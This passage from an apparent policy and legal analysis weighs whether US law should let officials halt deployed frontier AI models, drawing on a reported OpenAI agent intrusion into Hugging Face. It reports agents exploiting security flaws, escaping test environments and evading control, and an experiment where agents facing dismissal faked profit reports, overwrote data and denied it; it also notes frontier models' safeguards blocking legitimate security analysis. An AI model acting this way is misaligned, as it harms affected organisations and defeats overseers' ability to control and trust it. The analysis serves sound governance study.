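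The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for a halt order. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous agent system earlier that week. It did not yet know whose system it was. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model was responsible or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

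During the attack, therefore, officials could not have named OpenAI in an order. They could perhaps have issued orders to the companies whose services the agents were using, but the agents worked from many short-lived computing environments and kept moving the channels that controlled them. An order against one service might have been out of date by the time the company's lawyers had reviewed it.

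OpenAI learned of its role in the attack only after an internal investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing who was attacking them, but a halt order has to name the company it applies to. By the time OpenAI was identified, an order could have suspended further tests and preserved evidence, but it could not have stopped the attack.

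Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. A government order at that point could have paused the tests and might have prevented the breach. But someone would have had to tell the government about the signs, and the law would have had to cover internal testing.

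Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore cannot establish whether an official who saw the earlier warnings would have had enough evidence for an order.

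An order would also have had to describe its target carefully. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public at about the same time. If an official had suspended GPT-5.6 Sol by name, customers would have lost service while the research model kept running. An order to stop the test would have been better targeted.

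In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he thinks would have caused an international crisis. An American order would have had little direct force against such a company. People might also have blamed the wrong country in the days before anyone knew the source.

### The harm a shutdown can cause

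Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous in itself. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. An AI agent stopped partway through a task may have sent a payment without recording it, or cancelled one hospital appointment before booking another. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state.

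People who depend on a service may suffer even if the AI system is shut down smoothly. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Officials stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover and people have no other water. Some countries do depend on such plants, and in early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

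American rules already require hospitals, electricity companies and banks to plan for emergencies and recovery, but according to Perez, none requires them to be able to operate without AI. He proposes a duty to maintain a minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. Each industry would need its own minimum, since hospitals can't delay emergency care the way banks can delay some payments for a day.

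A customer could also fall back on an earlier version of the model, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring this. Anthropic left its older models running in June, so customers whose software could use them had an alternative. FRONTIER Act orders would normally leave earlier versions available too. But an earlier version may have the same flaw, and switching to it could create a new danger for a hospital that has never tested its software with that version.

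A broad halt could take a model away from the security teams that may need it most during an attack, while an attacker with open weights kept working. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it began analysing the July attack. It turned to frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It then used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Exempting verified security teams from an order would reduce this problem, provided that the developer could identify them quickly.

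Shutting down the whole model could disrupt hospitals and utilities that use it, so stopping one account, tool or capability is preferable where that would be enough. But a narrow stop takes longer to design and is more likely to miss part of the system. A regulator that wants to choose between a full and a narrow stop itself, instead of leaving the choice to the developer as SB 1047 would have done, needs to know beforehand which hospitals and utilities use the model and what they could use instead.

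### Preserving the evidence

A badly planned shutdown can also destroy records that investigators need. Cutting the power may corrupt an agent's logs, and closing a temporary server may erase them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records. But if the agent's program ran on another company's machines, an order to the developer alone might preserve the model's outputs without preserving the record of what the program did with them.

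The agent may alter the records before anyone stops it. In one experiment that Perez describes, AI agents acting as financial staff faced dismissal. They faked profit reports, overwrote the original data, and then denied doing either. Companies can guard against this by keeping a copy of the logs that the agent can't access.

Officials may have to choose between saving evidence and stopping harm quickly. If an AI agent is locking hospital records, taking a few minutes to copy a server's memory could let it lock more of them, but that memory might hold the keys to unlock them. Companies can avoid much of this conflict by continuously copying logs to a separate system. If they don't, investigators may be unable to work out what went wrong, and the regulator will have little basis for deciding when it is safe to redeploy the model.

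## Why has no US legislature granted the power, and should it?

No American legislature has passed an AI law that lets an official take a deployed frontier model offline. California and New York came closest, with bills that would have let the state ask a judge for an injunction. Governor Newsom vetoed California's, and Governor Hochul signed New York's only after legislators had agreed to remove its ban on dangerous models. Congress has not voted on a halt power, mostly because the White House resists new AI laws and the question became urgent only in the summer of 2026. The case for a statute is still stronger than the case against, because the government has already halted two models without one, but whether a statute would improve on that depends on its terms.

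### Why Congress has not acted

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, supporters of a halt power had to argue mostly from hypothetical disasters. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By mid-September the House had one week left before it broke for the midterm elections, WLRN reports, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

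Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Neither result is about shutting down models, though, and some voters in the exit poll may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

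President Trump is a bigger obstacle to the bills. In September he called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and said strict regulation would bankrupt the industry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, said he did not know what kind of regulation would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. A month later he was threatening uncooperative companies with export controls. So the administration seems less opposed to halting models than to rules about when it may do so. A statute with published criteria, hearings and expiry dates would remove some of officials' freedom while giving them little power they don't already claim.

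Competition with China has changed at least one policy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Trump dropped a planned 90-day review of new models after industry leaders argued it would slow American developers relative to China. The executive order he signed on 2 June allowed thirty days instead. But ten days later the Commerce Department took an American company's best models off the world market. The China argument seems to work better against routine checks than against emergency action.

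Developers have also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised about $100 million, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. It spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, and other legislators have probably noticed. But Truthout's figures don't show whether the donors got what they wanted. Lieu, who wrote the most direct halt bill in Congress, sits on the Democratic AI commission that Truthout criticises for its members' industry funding. Developers also want different things. Perez notes that Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, though the company reportedly helped to stall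 the Senate's draft.

The fight over preemption is older than the halt bills. In 2025 Republicans twice tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports that the Senate rejected the first attempt 99 to 1 and that supporters failed to get the second into the annual defence bill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that a patchwork of state laws favours large companies that can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*). Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace weaker state ones but would reject a federal limit on how strict state rules can be.

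Committees also compete for jurisdiction over AI. Saxena reports that the 269-page draft that produced the FRONTIER Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its writers split it into 11 bills. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a select committee on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a rough test of these last two explanations. It would preempt almost no state law and is before only one committee, Homeland Security, which has not voted on it. Preemption and jurisdiction may have slowed the larger bills, but they can't explain the lack of a vote on this one.

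Some people who take the risks seriously also doubt that anyone knows enough to write a good trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) see "considerable uncertainty and disagreement" about how to measure frontier risks and how to respond to them. They think regulation should mainly aim to reduce that uncertainty, at least for now. They would regulate large developers as organisations, because what an AI system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as on the model itself. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act roughly follow this approach by collecting information first. The uncertainty is a respectable reason to delay a halt power, but delay leaves officials without one if a developer's incident report describes an emergency.

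From January, Lieu will help set the House's agenda as chair of the Democratic caucus. That should get his bill more attention, but Trump could still veto it.

### The case for a statute

A developer that stops its own model gives up revenue and admits a mistake. Supporters of a statute can argue that even an honest company, under pressure to release its next model, may read ambiguous evidence in the way that is most comfortable for it. OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office also points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down at all.

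Litigation is also too slow to stop some emergencies. The Hugging Face attack lasted about sixty hours, and California sued four months later. A suit filed that late can still secure damages and better practices.

The best argument for granting the power, as the June order showed, is that officials already have export controls, which are less predictable than a defined power would be. R Street, which usually opposes regulation, complains that the Commerce Department acted on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria, and that any future administration could now do the same to any lab. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, wants the government to explain who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process.

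The Atlantic Council analysis proposes that the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after CAISI, the department's evaluation centre, had made a written finding against it. An emergency suspension would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which would go to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after thirty days unless officials renewed it on new evidence.

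These terms would probably have prevented the June order, since nobody had shown that Fable 5 was causing broad harm. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, they would also rule out a halt based only on a test result. The FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" standard deals with that case better. The thirty-day limit is sensible but would not have helped Anthropic, which had Fable 5 back in under three weeks.

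Some supporters also make a commercial argument. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets, much as brakes let people drive fast. A hospital might well prefer such a supplier, but the Pentagon treated Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude as a reason to exclude the company.

### The case against, and the replies

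Adam Thierer of R Street calls the Hugging Face attack a poor basis for a law. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says that the system did what it had been directed to do, and he thinks officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time. His objection to legislating from a single incident was fair in July but is weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models and California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. His doubt about timing is harder to answer, because for most of July's attack nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. A halt power alone would not solve that problem, but faster incident reporting would help. Congress could also set the statute to expire after a few years, so that legislators would have to review the evidence again.

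Thierer's second worry is a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. This can happen with detailed technical rules, such as a mandated shutdown mechanism. Regular drills would make it harder to comply only on paper. The objection applies much less to a power to order a halt, because companies can't comply with an order in advance. A developer that met the minimum could still be liable for negligence, since American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence.

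Thierer adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, and Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak commercial drone industry. But drone companies needed permission before they could fly, while an emergency power affects a company only when something has gone wrong. Boeing became one of the world's two dominant aircraft makers under a regulator that could ground its planes. A developer could still lose its lead during a long halt, which is another reason to prefer an order that disables only one capability.

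The most serious objection is that a government could use the power to punish companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute warns that a president could take a model off the market because he considered it "too woke". Cato overstates its case when it says that a company has no way to challenge an order whose reasons the government need not publish, since Legion LegalTech sued over the June order, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic to make an example of it. But Cato is right that someone has to bring such a case and win it while the penalty is already in effect. According to Reason, similar fears helped defeat an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010.

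Cato objects to undefined power, and that objection supports a narrow statute at least as much as no statute. A narrow statute would require a written finding about a specific danger, set an early expiry date, and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. It would protect companies much less if officials could ignore it and send another export letter. The FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause would make that harder, but the AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power and leave the old ones in place.

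### Would a halt violate free speech?

The First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the text that people use models to create, and perhaps a model's algorithms, but not its weights, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The paper's main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. An appeals court treated his source code as speech because other programmers could read it. Weights are more like object code, which only machines read. But the precedent is weak because the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a final ruling on the question.

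An order against a model would also affect its users, who have their own right to receive information. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), over a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld the law because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about what people said on the app. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to an order to stop an agent from hacking into hospitals.

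An order based on what a model tells people, such as how to make a pathogen, would be harder to defend because it depends on content. A judge might see it as a prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher explain that courts allow a classic prior restraint only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system with proper procedures. But in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. If judges applied that rule to a content-based halt, they might well strike down the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows without ordinary court review. An order against a model for being "woke" would almost certainly fail under any of these tests.

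Mark and Scher also say that new legislation is needed, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. This is another reason to doubt that a president could halt a model under the Defense Production Act.

### Hearings and compensation

The government normally has to give a company notice and a hearing before it takes away valuable property. Mark and Scher think this rule poses little difficulty for a law requiring approval before release, since a developer may not yet be entitled to sell its model. It poses more difficulty for halting a deployed model, because the company already has customers to lose.

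Emergencies are an established exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials close a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger. The operator could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the closure lapsed after thirty days unless officials held a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act also gives the Secretary five days to answer a company, but its orders never lapse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could have to wait thirty days for a hearing after requesting one. Courts would probably accept both timetables in a real emergency, but a developer that lost its main product for a month because of a faulty test could reasonably argue that it should have been heard sooner.

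The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but it would probably not require any for a short safety halt. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. A developer would have a much stronger claim if officials seized its weights and used them. Congress could compensate companies for mistaken orders, as Alex Sobel's British clause would have let a court do. That would be fairer to the companies, but it might make officials slower to act.

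### What the 2010 drilling ban shows

A judge can also reject a halt because officials explained it badly. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. On 28 May, with oil still pouring from the well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new wells in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Companies that supplied the rigs with ships and services sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the ban on 22 June.

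The law clearly let Salazar's department suspend drilling that threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm, but Feldman faulted his reasoning in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010). The department's report said that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. They had reviewed a draft proposing a narrower ban, on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and several publicly rejected the version that Salazar adopted. He did not explain why he set the threshold at 500 feet or how long the safety improvements would take. Feldman concluded that the companies would probably prove that the department had acted arbitrarily, according to Russell's *Moratorium Struck Down* (2010).

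Salazar's drilling ban was broader than the FAA's grounding order, though David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, thought it no different from grounding a fleet after a 747 had crashed (Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). The FAA grounded one aircraft type after finding similarities between two crashes, while Salazar stopped 33 rigs, run by many companies, after one had exploded. An order against a single AI model with a demonstrated fault would be like the FAA's, but an order against every model above some computing threshold, because one of them had escaped, would be like Salazar's and would need a much better explanation.

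The companies gained little from their victory. On 8 July the appeals court refused to reinstate the ban, partly because Salazar had not shown that anyone was likely to start drilling during the appeal (ELR, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar*, 2010). Four days later he issued a second ban, which Feldman thought was arguably not substantially different. In September the appeals court declined to rule on the injunction against the first ban, calling it "legally and practically dead" (Drew, *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation*, 2010). Salazar lifted the second ban in October, but regulators approved no comparable new drilling until February 2011. Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing the second ban (ELR), but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new one.

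Drew suggests that the early win may have persuaded oil companies to keep their rigs in the Gulf, since only two of the 33 had left by late August, but the companies could also have been waiting to see how long the ban would last. Drew criticises Feldman for considering mainly the ban's economic harm and not the environmental harm it was meant to prevent. A judge weighing a developer's lost revenue against harm that has not yet happened could make the same mistake.

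An AI developer could act on a court victory faster than a drilling company could, because it can restore a hosted model within hours. It might still hesitate if it knew officials were preparing another order. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by barring the Secretary from repeating a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. In June, Anthropic could not have brought a case like Hornbeck's, because Congress exempted export controls from court review for arbitrary reasoning.

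### Should an agency or a judge act first?

The main dispute over design is whether officials should need a judge's approval before halting a model. Anthropic's draft would require it, while both House bills and California's proposal would let officials halt the model first and defend the order later.

An agency is faster than a court, though by less than people tend to assume. A judge can issue a restraining order the same day, but only after government lawyers have gathered evidence and written a petition. If that preparation took twelve hours, a fifth of an attack as long as the one on Hugging Face would have passed. In the Hugging Face attack, however, officials would have lost far more time finding out whom to name in an order.

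An agency should make more accurate decisions than a judge because it has technical staff, but CAISI may lack this advantage, since the Atlantic Council describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. A judge has no technical staff and may hear only the government's side at an urgent hearing. But officials who have to justify an order to an outsider are more likely to notice its weaknesses. Salazar might have had to explain his 500-foot limit, and Lutnick might have had to explain why a threat from Chinese military intelligence required a licence for Canadians.

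Prior approval protects best against abuse, particularly a short halt meant as punishment. Later review works when a measure stays in force long enough for a court to consider it, as the Pentagon's blacklisting did. It offers much less protection when officials can halt a product for three weeks and then allow it back in exchange for promises. But officials impatient with prior approval may go back to export controls or private pressure if the statute leaves those options open.

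Congress has combined the two approaches before. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can start emergency surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. With a similar rule for AI, Lutnick would have had to defend his letter to a judge by 19 June. Anthropic could still have lost a week's business to a bad order, but that is a much smaller loss than it would face from an open-ended suspension.

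The argument for acting before any hearing depends more on how fast the harm is spreading than on how large it might become. An agent that is locking more hospital records every minute would justify acting first, but a newly discovered jailbreak usually wouldn't. According to the White House, officials spent hours pleading with Anthropic before they sent the June letter. Government lawyers could have used that time to go before a judge.
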